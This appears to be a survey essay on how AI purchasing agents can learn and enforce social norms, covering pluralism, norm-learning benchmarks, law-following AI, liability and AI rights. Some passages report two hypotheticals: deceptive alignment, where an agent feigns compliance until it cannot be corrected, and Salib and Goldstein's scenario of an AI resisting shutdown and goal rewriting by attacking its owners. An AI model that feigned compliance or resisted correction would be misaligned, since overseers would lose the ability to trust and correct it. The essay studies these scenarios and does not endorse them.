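The moral graph relies on people being able to recognise some values as wiser than others. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that this can be the basis for living together. They think much alignment research assumes that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one ethics. They instead treat disagreement as permanent, and argue that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even when people never come to share one another's values. The paper is an opinion piece without experiments. The virtual assembly offers some support to both sides, since views moved together on prisons but not at all on Brexit.

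Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles:

- Contextual grounding: an AI system should have detailed information about where it is working, for whom and under which customs.
- Community customisation: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: a system should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval after its release.
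- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share decisions, with overlapping authority and defined roles.

These principles suit many everyday cases. A comedy writer and a technical support desk can use the same underlying model with different standards for jokes, and neither has to adopt the other's. The principles are harder to apply when one community's norm affects people outside it. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Suppose the bakery takes orders through an AI agent, and the couple uses another agent to place their order.

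Contextual grounding gives both agents information about the baker's faith, the couple's wedding and the local law. Customisation then makes each agent behave as its own community expects, so the bakery's agent declines the order and the couple's agent insists on it. Continual adaptation doesn't help much either, because the baker's congregation praises the refusal while other customers stay away, and the bakery's agent has no neutral way to decide whose reaction to learn from.

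The remaining principle, polycentric governance, allows several authorities to make rules about the same case. A legislature may have banned such refusals, a court may have allowed an exception, and the ordering platform may have a stricter rule. If these conflict, someone must make the final decision, and nothing in the four principles determines who. Leibo and colleagues could reply that societies already have ways to settle this. They note that people often accept a ruling they dislike if they consider the process valid, and that coercion is sometimes necessary, as when the US government enforced school desegregation. That reply is reasonable where courts function and have authority over both parties, but it is weaker when the baker and the couple live under different governments, as the users of a global platform often do.

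Customisation also raises the question of who speaks for a community. A gay member of the baker's congregation might not want the assistant its leaders designed for members. He needs some authority outside the group to protect him, or at least the freedom to use another assistant. Leibo and colleagues would have the provider of the underlying model enforce some fundamental safety rules for everyone. This would give him some protection, but a few companies would decide which rules are fundamental, so power would be less dispersed than the word "polycentric" suggests.

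The dispute with *Full-Stack Alignment* matters less for design than it first appears to. Communities can reasonably set their own standards for what happens among willing members, but they need a common rule once an agent's conduct affects outsiders. Both sides can try to improve that rule by exchanging reasons, whether or not they expect to agree in the end. The two papers differ more about how to judge change. *Full-Stack Alignment* holds that general moral principles justify the rejection of slavery, and that a model based only on shifting preferences leaves this out. Leibo and colleagues regard morality as a human invention for living together. An AI system that followed their account would have less ground for resisting an unjust change that most people had accepted.

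### Who has to act on the answer

Public input can change important systems, as it did for kidney transplants in the United States. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and other people affected objected to an allocation method that gave weight to the years of life a recipient could expect to gain. Over 20 years, many rounds of consultation led to a new algorithm that weighed ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups welcomed it.

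The public constitution had no comparable force. Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for comparison, and Anthropic kept the power to decide which constitution its products would follow. A developer that wanted to bind itself to the public's answer could promise in advance to adopt every principle above a certain score, or to publish its reasons for each principle it rejects. The second promise seems easier to keep, because participants may ask for things that are unsafe or contradict one another. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such contradictions, and they accept that choosing between conflicting principles needs much more human input.

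For a large developer, participants' time is probably harder to find than money. The virtual assembly handled three questions an hour. At that pace, 200 people would need about 32 hours each to discuss all 95 ideas in the public constitution, or some 6,300 hours in total. At $15.50 an hour, the minimum that Huang and colleagues paid their raters, this would cost just under $100,000, not counting recruitment, staff and experts. But few people can give up 32 hours, and those who can may differ from the rest of the public. Voting on Polis is much quicker, though it collects far less of people's reasoning.

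The consultation can be quick, since the virtual assembly needed only three weeks. Retraining takes longer, so a developer could put urgent changes into the model's standing instructions first and train on them later. It could also keep each consultation small by asking again only about principles on which opinion seems to be changing. A new random sample each time, including some people who rarely use AI, would help show whether AI assistants had caused any change in the public's views.

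*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. A developer could then ask new questions as often as it wished. But a representative relies on a stored picture of the person, and models tend to miss changes of mind that people do not announce. An assembly of representatives could therefore endorse, within seconds, values that people no longer hold. Organisers would have to keep putting some of the same questions to the people themselves, and give their answers priority where they differed from the representatives'.

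## Teaching AI agents to read norms as they act

Agents will meet cases that nobody thought to raise, however often their developer consults the public. For example, the public constitution could not have specified what a purchasing agent should do on the morning journalists exposed its cheapest supplier. To act well in such a case, an agent has to work out what the people around it accept at that moment, as a new employee does in the first weeks of a job.

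### Why no instruction covers every case

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation that may arise. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a user's instructions to an AI agent are always incomplete. The user cannot foresee every situation the agent will face, and even when she can, she usually can't tell in advance what the best response would be. The timber manager might have imagined that a supplier would fall into disgrace, but she could hardly have known how much extra her customers would then pay for clean oak, or whether a denial from the mill would satisfy them.

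Hadfield and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agent pursuing an incomplete goal may take resources away from things the goal does not measure and spend them on things it does. If the instruction mentions price but not the sawmill's safety record, the agent has reason to give up a great deal of safety to save one cent.

Human employees face the same gaps in their contracts and rely on laws and customs to fill them. A buyer whose boss tells him to find cheap oak knows without asking that he shouldn't steal it. If a dispute arises over something the contract omits, a court can read in a term that the trade takes for granted. But laws and customs have gaps too. A statute may require independent proof of origin without defining "independent", so a buyer can't tell whether a laboratory that the mill pays would qualify. There is no answer to look up until a court, a regulator or a consensus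 in the trade settles the question, so the purchasing agent has to predict how it will be settled.

### Who labels conduct and who punishes it

In 2012 Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a theory of how such decisions become binding. A classification institution, which may be a court, a council or simply custom, labels some conduct as punishable. Ordinary members of the group then punish that conduct, even if they were not the victims. This third-party punishment includes mockery, criticism and refusing to trade. For example, a buyer who stops buying from a mill because it cheated somebody else, in a way the trade condemns, is enforcing a norm rather than retaliating.

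The theory assumes only that members pursue their own interests and avoid what others will predictably punish. Neither assumption requires the members to be human, so Hadfield and colleagues can apply the theory to a market where some traders are AI agents.

Suppose a seller of oak gains 10 by lying about where the wood came from. It has six possible customers, and loses 3 for each one who then refuses to deal with it. If all six refuse, the lie costs 18, so the seller does better by being honest. If three of the buyers are replaced by purchasing agents that look only at price and quality and never refuse anyone, the lie costs 9, so cheating pays. Four refusals would be enough to deter the lie, so the first two agents to enter this market make no visible difference, but the third removes the deterrent.

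Hadfield and colleagues think AI agents should take part in enforcement, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. If agents replace human trading partners on a large scale and do not do this, people will have less reason to obey democratically made laws and norms, even if the agents themselves break no rules.

The state could make up the shortfall, so the example does not prove that agents must punish. A fine of 20 that the seller expects to pay one time in ten adds 2 to the expected cost of lying, which brings it to 11 and makes honesty more profitable again. Hadfield and colleagues would answer that litigation is slow and expensive, and that state enforcement itself depends on police officers, judges and voters who choose to uphold it. The case for agents that punish is therefore strongest in trades that officials rarely check.

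A buyer who refuses a cheap seller also gives up the low price, so each buyer would rather leave the refusing to others. Why people punish anyway is an open question. They may have an innate taste for it, they may fear being punished themselves if they don't, or they may want to show support for a social order that could otherwise collapse. An AI agent will have such a motive only if its training, its instructions or the consequences for its owner provide one.

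Buyers must also punish the same offences. Suppose late delivery would also save the seller 10. If three of the six buyers refuse only sellers who lie about origin, and the other three refuse only those who deliver late, each offence costs the seller 9, so both are profitable. Small groups can agree on what counts as an offence by talking. As a group grows and becomes more diverse, it needs an identifiable body to settle doubtful cases. In the theory, members will follow that body only if its rulings are stable, general, clear, neutral and impersonal, because otherwise they cannot predict what the others will punish. Such a body also lets a group change its rules without losing order, as when legislatures made seat belts compulsory.

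### Competence and compliance

Normative competence, one of two qualities that Hadfield and colleagues say an agent needs, is the ability to do well without knowing in advance what the community labels wrong and how it reacts. In their formal version, the agent starts with beliefs about many possible sets of labels and sanctions, and revises them as it sees how people respond. They then compare its results with those of an agent that already knew the rules. If the informed agent would earn an average reward of 100 and the newcomer earns 93, the shortfall is 7. The shortfall can't always shrink to zero, because if the only way to discover a rule is to break it, every newcomer is penalized at least once.

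One way to make such revisions is Bayesian rule induction, which Tan Zhi-Xuan, lead author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, has worked on. Tan discusses it in *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The agent weighs each observation by how much likelier it would be if a norm existed than if it didn't. Suppose the timber agent starts with a 20% estimate that the trade condemns buying from the mill. If the norm exists, 90% of buyers will avoid the mill. If it doesn't, half will avoid it anyway because of distance or quality. After watching five buyers in a row avoid the mill, the agent should raise its estimate to about 83%.

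A single sanction can be stronger evidence than that. Suppose the agent sees a furniture maker lose a customer over the mill, which would happen in 30% of months if the norm existed and in 1% if it didn't. Seeing this raises the agent's estimate that the norm exists from 20% to 88%. An agent that can make both kinds of inference may be able to learn the rule without offending anyone.

Normative compliance means keeping to the community's classifications even when a breach would probably go unpunished. Hadfield and colleagues measure it by counting how many more sanctionable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the community's established pattern, giving later acts less weight. Suppose wood from the disgraced mill saves €200 an order, each order has a 1 in 100 chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm €5,000. The expected loss is €50 an order, so an agent that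 weighs only consequences will keep buying. The agent may be highly competent, but every order counts against its compliance, whether or not anyone finds out.

The paper compares a compliant agent to a person guided by what Adam Smith called the impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer of one's conduct. Such a person tries to avoid deserving blame, which is harder than avoiding blame.

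### A supplier case from start to finish

In one of the paper's cases, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability. There may be thousands of suppliers, too many for a person to check every choice. The agent then sees a message from a local elected official urging the retailer to stop buying from one of them. In one version, the supplier is alleged to have opposed the official's re-election, and in another, to have used unfair labour practices. The agent's instructions don't cover either situation.

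To help AI agents read norms, Hadfield and colleagues propose a model specification institution, a body that writes standards for agents and answers their questions about particular cases. A retailers' trade association, for example, could set one up before its members' agents receive messages pressing them to choose suppliers on political grounds. The institution would choose participants by fixed rules, perhaps as a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury. They would write a model specification with a general norm, such as that agents should not give in to political pressure when they choose suppliers. The institution would produce labelled examples and a model that scores conduct by this norm, and developers could use both to train agents. It would also run an online service that agents could query as they work.

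When the message arrives, the agent compares it with the specification. Dropping a supplier because it opposed an official is plainly giving in to political pressure, so the agent can probably settle that version from the specification and keep the supplier. The labour allegation is harder to settle because a court may not have confirmed it, and people may disagree about the labour rules themselves. The agent therefore asks the service, which either refers the question to a human jury or predicts what such a jury would decide. The institution keeps giving juries real cases so that its predictions stay close to their judgement.

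Suppose the answer is that members may drop a supplier after a court finding but not on an official's word. The agent then needs to know whether a finding exists, which it could check through a state-run service. If there is none, the agent keeps buying. If a court later rules against the supplier, the agent can stop ordering, and its refusal becomes part of the punishment. Certificates, registries and reputation systems could also help other firms' agents respond if the retailer gained a reputation for yielding to officials.

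This arrangement goes further than the public constitution because democratic procedures, rather than the developer, would determine who takes part, and agents could get answers about cases nobody had foreseen. But it remains a proposal, and a trade association is an awkward place to start, because suppliers have as much at stake as retailers and would have no seat unless the selection rules gave them one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that deliberation by citizens chosen by lot has failed to deliver in practice, and cites President Macron's assemblies in France.

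If agents rely on predictions of what a jury would decide, a thousand of them might act on a wrong prediction before a real jury considers the question. Even a correct prediction can go out of date, as can an AI representative's model of a person.

### What agents learn from a community

If no institution has an answer, an agent has to learn from the people around it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well language models do this. It placed a newcomer in a simple grid world, such as a café or a clothing store, with five to nine scripted characters who already lived under a hidden norm. The newcomer had its own errand, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. Whenever anyone broke the norm, a red X marked them for one step.

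The researchers invented 50 arbitrary norms so that models could not rely on customs they had read about. Some norms put a door or a zone off limits, and others set the shape of a queue or who could claim which seat. After 200 steps of interaction, each model carried its final description of the norm into new episodes and could no longer revise it. An episode counted as a success only if the model finished its errand without breaking the norm.

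| Model | Success in the familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of the small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once it knew what the norm was, so most of its failures came from not working the norm out. Claude finished 95.7% of its errands in the familiar layout, but often broke the norm on the way. It did best on norms about where people may go, at 69.4%, and worst on norms about sharing out seats and other resources, at 30.3%.

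People reached 88%, but that figure overstates how well an average newcomer would do. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, so each norm got about four attempts, and Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each. They included the figure to show that people can solve the tasks.

The models learned mostly from their own punishments. Their descriptions of the norm improved most after they broke it, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that characters must keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept to this rule for 56 steps while others made 173 moves that contradicted it and went unpunished. It dropped the rule only when one of its own moves received a red X. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others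 and on their own mistakes.

Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on others from the same families. Its success rate rose from 0 to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other characters' behaviour. A larger model might gain more, but the researchers did not train one.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, used a setting in which a newcomer can learn much less from being punished. The newcomer joins two other AI agents who discuss difficult exam questions. The two share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden convention, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". Anyone else gets the reply "No response." A newcomer that could consult its last ten debates still largely failed to follow the convention, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet.

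Performance rose considerably when the researchers added a normative module, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message to fit what it has seen of the group. Some modules first wrote down a guess at the rule, and one compared messages that had received a reply with messages that had not. Results still varied widely with the kind of convention and the language model used.

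The modules had particular trouble telling a norm from a habit. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced, such as writing in lowercase, and the newcomers copied these too. The better a newcomer followed the real norm, the more quirks it tended to copy. Copying everything is a reasonable precaution when it has no downside, so the researchers added one by limiting messages to 200 words and giving some members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers did not become more selective. With the strongest model, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half. Earlier research found that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

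*NormGym* suggests otherwise. It gave every scripted character an irrelevant habit, but GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm. The model also kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms tested. However, it had already mastered those norms, and the red X showed it exactly which move had broken one. In the debates, "No response" could be a reaction to anything in a message. Human disapproval is often closer to that silence than to a red X, so the debate results are probably the better guide to how agents would cope in an office or a trade.

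An agent may also have to judge whether an institution still has any authority. *Normative Modules* (2024) tested this in a fruit-harvesting game in which an institution announced what was allowed but the other players ignored it. Agents with a normative module were better than agents without one at noticing this and disregarding the institution. That ability would matter when everyone has stopped following a law that has not been repealed.

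Neither of the 2026 experiments changed a norm partway through, so they do not show how agents adapt to change. The way the models learned suggests that they would adapt better to a stricter norm than to a relaxed one. If a community starts to punish something an agent does, the agent will soon be sanctioned, which is the evidence it uses best. If the community stops punishing something the agent avoids, the agent can find out only by watching others do it, and the models learned very little from watching others. In *NormGym*, the stronger models' accuracy improved mainly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking norms and seeing the consequences. An agent that formed its view of a trade's norms in its first week might therefore be slow to revise it two years later.

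### Norms that people could justify to one another

A purchasing agent can infer its community's norms perfectly and still do harm that no one has yet learned to punish. Contractualist alignment, which Zhi-Xuan proposed in 2022, is an attempt to address this. Contractualism, an ethical tradition associated with John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, judges a rule by whether people could justify it to one another. Zhi-Xuan treats the norms of an AI system's role as an incomplete contract with all the overlapping communities it works in, not just with its user. Where the contract doesn't cover a situation, the agent should look for terms those communities could accept.

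One way to find such terms is to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Suppose a purchasing agent reserves delivery slots with ten hauliers and cancels nine at the last minute. No custom forbids this, because few human buyers would have had the patience to do it. But if every buyer's agent did it, nobody could get a slot, and even the agent's owner would object. The test therefore rules out the practice before the hauliers have organised any punishment.

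One critic of the proposal objected that existing norms are made for human habits and limitations, and would fail in a society of octopuses even if the octopuses studied people closely. The critic gave the example of lobbying, where the rules may depend on a balance between the power to spread ideas and the power to resist them. AI systems that are more persuasive than elite debaters could upset that balance without breaking any rules.

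Zhi-Xuan partly accepted this objection, but thought it would apply strongly only once AI systems ran most of the economy. Until then, they would mostly assist people in existing roles, existing laws or extensions of them would be enough, and society would have time to adjust. Zhi-Xuan conceded that a faster transition would make the objection very relevant. But Zhi-Xuan seems too relaxed about individual markets. The hauliers would be in trouble as soon as a few large customers used such agents, long before AI systems ran most of the economy. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is a partial remedy, but only if agents can and will apply the answer to themselves.

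Another critic doubted that anyone understands societies well enough to design new roles in time. The critic cited China, which went through decades of conflict after failing to devise institutions that could meet the challenge of industrial Europe.

### Literal and feigned compliance

An agent can follow a norm's wording but defeat its purpose. If the law requires a certificate from an independent laboratory, the agent might accept one from a laboratory that belongs to the mill owner's brother. Zhi-Xuan distinguishes mere compliance, which follows the letter of a norm, from wilful compliance, which includes its unspoken terms, and enlightened compliance, which follows the principles behind it. The critic who brought up octopuses thought that anything short of enlightened compliance would produce rules-lawyering that alienates people. Zhi-Xuan agreed that literal reading is not enough, and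 suggested that an agent should consider several interpretations, allow for missing terms and ask people when it is unsure.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using the methods of legal interpretation to do this. Judges have long experience of reading a rule in light of its purpose, and most would quickly reject the brother's laboratory. But they also disagree about method, so an agent trained in legal interpretation would still have to predict which reading its own courts would adopt.

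Better interpretation does not solve the harder problem of feigned compliance. A system might follow norms while people can still correct it and stop once they can't, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Zhi-Xuan replied to this objection that the proposal concerns what developers should train a system to aim at, and that they must still make sure the system really adopts that aim. Zhi-Xuan was less worried than many researchers about the second task, but acknowledged that this was a minority view.

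Progress in normative competence could even make feigning easier. Wynn and colleagues warn that models able to adopt a group's conventions smoothly could lower the barriers to deceptive conformity and manipulation. The Knight paper's measure of compliance includes undetected breaches, but evaluators would still have to find those breaches to count them. A developer could give the agent chances to cheat that look unobserved, though a very competent agent might recognise the test. High scores on experiments like *NormGym* would therefore be reassuring only alongside separate evidence of how agents behave when they are unlikely to be sanctioned.

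### Room for reform

People have often improved norms by breaking them. In a segregated town, an agent that accurately predicted punishment would have advised a shopkeeper against serving customers of all races, and an agent that enforced local norms would have joined a boycott of his shop if he did. Hadfield and colleagues partly allow for deliberate dissent. They want an agent to tell whether a user means to contest a norm or is breaking it by mistake, and to explain the likely consequences to her. The shopkeeper's agent could then help him, but his suppliers' agents might still refuse to deal with him.

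More reliable enforcement also makes it harder to defy a norm. In the market with six buyers, suppose the trade condemns a harmless practice worth 10 to the seller. If each human buyer refuses to buy only half the time, the seller expects to lose 9, and the practice can survive long enough for people to see that it does no harm. Six agents that refuse every time raise the loss to 18 and end the practice at once. Society would lose some of the experiments through which it learns that a norm is mistaken.

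Zhi-Xuan answers this worry by proposing that AI systems follow what people would agree to after fair deliberation, which may differ from what they do now. The systems could point out contradictions between existing rules and propose revisions, but would generally need people's consent before acting on them. A critic replied that unanimous agreement will never come, and that under simple majority rule 60% of the public could decide to exploit the other 40%. Minorities would therefore need some protection before the deliberation began. Constitutions and courts provide such protection in many countries. Where they do not, an agent that waits for consent will leave unjust norms in place, though this is probably safer than letting the agent decide which norms to overturn.

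### The power to punish

Agents that punish could gain political influence even without a vote. Hadfield and colleagues would not want them to pressure trading partners over support for a political party. But the line between upholding the law and taking sides depends on the community. In another of their supplier cases, a salesperson's emails disparage a racial group or a political party. One community might want agents to avoid the firm over the racial remarks but ignore the political ones. Another might hold that free speech makes both irrelevant to business, and a third might expect agents to reject the firm for either.

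Agents could apply any decision a community makes more uniformly than people ever do. If all six buyers in the example used the same model, an innocent seller could lose 18 overnight because of a single error, whereas six human buyers would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same week. A government that controlled the classification institution could also turn a whole market against a critic without passing a law.

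Developers could reduce these dangers by having agents refuse to trade with a seller only when a court or a properly constituted institution has confirmed an offence. The agent would tell the seller the reason, the seller could appeal, and the agent's user could overrule it. Some offenders would escape, since many breaches of custom never reach any court. This would do little harm while agents are few, because in the market with six buyers, two agents could stay out of enforcement altogether without making cheating profitable. As agents take over more of the buying, letting offenders escape would do more harm, but so could punishing the wrong seller.

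## Holding AI agents to law and reputation, and what they do among themselves

Buyers can punish a dishonest seller only if they recognise it when it comes back. In the market with six buyers, a lie about the origin of oak earned the seller 10 and cost it 18 once all six refused to deal with it. If the seller is an AI agent whose owner can relaunch it under a new name for 2, the refusals cost the owner 2 instead of 18, so lying is profitable again even though every buyer enforces the norm.

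### What a sanction requires

To punish an AI agent, an institution has to know which agent acted and what it did. It also needs a person or firm that is responsible for the agent, and something the owner or the agent can lose.

AI agents are harder to identify than people or companies because it isn't obvious what counts as one agent. Thousands of firms may run agents on the same model, so barring the model because of one dishonest timber seller would also bar a school that uses it to order books. A single running copy may last only a few minutes, which is too short to earn a reputation. The most workable unit is probably one operator's agent, with its particular instructions and tools. But the operator can replace its model overnight, and the agent's record would then describe how a different system behaved.

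A deposit, forfeited if a lie is proven, gives the owner something to lose. If every lie is discovered, a deposit of more than 8 makes lying unprofitable again. If only half of the lies are discovered, the deposit has to exceed 18, which might keep small honest sellers out of the market.

Several tools could help hold AI agents to law and reputation. An identifier is a name that others can check, usually with a cryptographic key that only the holder can use. A certificate is a signed statement about the holder, such as who operates the agent or which tests it has passed. A registry links the identifier to a responsible person, and a reputation system collects reports of past conduct. People and companies have long had all of these, but in 2026 most of the equivalents for agents were still proposals.

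| Tool | For people and companies | For AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Passports, company numbers | Proposed; no authority that all organisations trust |
| Certificate | Professional licences, website certificates | No general scheme |
| Registry | Company registers | Proposed |
| Reputation system | Credit records, seller ratings | Proposed; researchers have tested conduct records in simulated markets |
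| Liability | Long established | Falls on the people and firms behind the agent |
| Insurance | Long established | Policies specific to AI have begun to appear |

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, note that agents from different organisations have no shared source of trust, and that privacy law limits how much firms can pool their logs. They also describe a proposal from Google DeepMind researchers for permanent cryptographic identities and records that nobody can alter.

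Some operators will have a reason to leave their agents unlabelled. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner who was either a human or a bot. The researchers sometimes misreported which. Bots were better than humans at winning cooperation, but lost this advantage when people learned that they were bots. Even the operator of an honest agent may therefore do better by not labelling it, unless the law or its trading partners require a label.

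### Agents that obey the law by design

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that obey them. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its user without regard to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about henchmen in government, because a human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, and a merely obedient agent would have neither motive.

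*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study, traces the proposal to the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that someone who acts for another must still obey the law. A human buyer who knowingly handles stolen timber cannot excuse himself by saying his employer told him to. Without that rule, employers could profit from illegal acts by delegating them.

Older proposals for law-abiding machines had programmers translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and court decisions, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. That would help an agent keep up with social change. If the timber agent had checked the law before each order, it would have stopped buying from the disgraced mill on the day the new statute took effect, without retraining or a new instruction. But it would still have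 bought from the mill in the months before the statute, when customers had already turned against the mill.

Law also has a better claim to bind everyone than a developer's own idea of good values. Legislatures make it through procedures the public can influence, and people broadly agree on where to find it. Courts settle disputes about what it means, whereas no institution has final authority over disputes about ethics.

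A legislature could place the duty on whoever develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues want officials to test any agent meant for government work in which lawless conduct would threaten life or liberty, and to reject those that score too low. They are unsure how far to extend this to private firms, since an approval system could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

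An agent can follow the law and still do harm that the law doesn't cover. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that some conduct is harmless when people do it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems. The purchasing agents that each reserved ten delivery slots caused this kind of harm. Many offences also depend on intent, which courts cannot simply apply to software. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

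AI agents that obey the law strictly may cause problems even where the law is sound. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, summarise a meeting of more than forty scholars. One theme was that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Legislators may write a broad rule on the assumption that officials will enforce it selectively. If every agent then follows it to the letter, the rule becomes much stricter, though no one voted for the change. Developers would also have to decide whether agents should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. Judges disagree on that question, and the developers' choice would settle it for millions of cases.

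### Liability on the people behind the agent

People can be held liable for harm their AI agents cause without creating a new kind of legal person. Negligence law may already cover some cases, and courts could extend to AI agents the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. O'Keefe and colleagues list stronger measures. A court could treat the use of an AI henchman, an agent willing to break the law for its user, as negligence in itself, or award extra damages against a developer who recklessly failed to make an agent law-abiding. A legislature could also penalise an agent's illegal act even if it caused no harm.

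Liability has little effect on owners who cannot pay for the damage their agents cause. Suppose a trading firm with assets of €50,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing €1 million in damage. The expected damage is €10,000, but the firm can lose only its €50,000, so its own expected loss is €500. It will not spend €2,000 on a safeguard that removes the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent €10,000 in expected damage.

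Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers charged less to firms that installed the safeguard, but some workshop participants doubted that insurers would manage it. According to the workshop's proceedings, insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made firms much more secure, and it is unclear whether insurers can gather enough data to price the risks of AI agents.

Victims also have to discover the wrong and prove what caused it, which becomes harder if agents can hide what they do. Legal immunities shield governments from many claims. And an agent might commit a crime while carrying out an innocent request, when it would be unjust to hold the user fully responsible. For these reasons, O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following design in addition to liability. The combination seems better than either alone, because tests before release will miss some agents that break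 the law, and liability gives their owners a reason to keep watching them.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

Both designs assume that people can control the agent or its owner. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider systems that have roughly human ability or somewhat more, pursue different goals from their owners, and can plan to avoid being switched off. Under present law, such a system would have no rights or duties, and its developer would own it and everything it earned. If the AI shared 40% of the developer's goals, the developer would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. The AI would expect this and try to prevent it, and the police and courts would side with the developer.

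Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or rewriting its goals. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | People 3, AI 3 | People 0, AI 5 |
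| People attack | People 5, AI 0 | People 1, AI 1 |

If people stay peaceful, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If they attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1 each.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties hardly helps, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A right not to be switched off fails because it helps the AI only by making people worse off. Suppose the right moves 2.5 points from people to the AI when both are peaceful. The AI now gets 5.5 from peace and prefers it to attacking, but people get only 0.5 and have more reason than before to attack. No division of these points makes both sides prefer peace, because each needs more than 5 and peace yields only 6 in total. The AI would also have good reason to doubt that people would keep honouring the right as it grew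 more capable.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the same private-law rights as corporations to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because nobody would be left to go to court after a breach, but ordinary contracts create value. For example, people might give an AI computing power to use for its own ends in return for a cure for a cancer. The AI would need property rights to keep what it receives, and the right to sue anyone who steals or destroys its property.

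If such trade is worth 1 a year to each side for ten years, each side gets 13 from mutual peace. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5, because the attack ends the trade, so neither side wants to strike first.

Mutual attack is still a stable outcome, though, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting. With trade worth 10, each side prefers peace if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to keep it. If trade were worth only 2.5, each side would have to be at least two-thirds sure. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help here too, by giving both sides a known arrangement to coordinate on. That seems right, but it means the rights have to be in place and credible before a crisis begins.

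The argument weakens as the AI becomes stronger. If it could take everything at no risk and gain 20, the prospect of gaining 13 from trade would not restrain it. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal may not restrain a system that could reliably overpower humanity, but they expect people to remain useful to very capable systems for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either on research worth 1,000 or on ten timber inspections, while a person can do one inspection an hour. Each inspection the AI does costs it 100 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person anything less than that, even though it works ten times as fast.

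Cheap copying undermines this reply. If the AI can start another copy to do the inspections for 5 each in electricity and hardware, it will pay a person less than 5, which may not be enough to live on. Comparative advantage also shows only that hiring people is better for the AI than doing without their work, not that it is better than taking the land and power stations they use.

Copies also make the courts' work harder. Salib and Goldstein think that millions of copies with identical goals would act as one decision-maker, which fits their two-sided game. But a court would have to decide whether a creditor with a judgment against one copy can seize the property of the others. If the creditor can't, one copy can hold the assets while another cheats. If the creditor can, copies that have since received different instructions will lose property over something they had no part in.

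If the timber agent is law-following, it stops ordering when the statute takes effect. If only the firm is liable, the agent keeps ordering until the manager learns of the risk and changes its instruction. If the agent has property, a court can make it pay from its own funds, which gives it a reason to watch the law. But when an agent merely carries out a manager's instructions, owning property adds little except a way for the firm to avoid paying. Salib and Goldstein designed this arrangement for systems that would otherwise fight their owners, and it should not be used until there is good evidence that such systems exist.

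### A public rulebook with penalties

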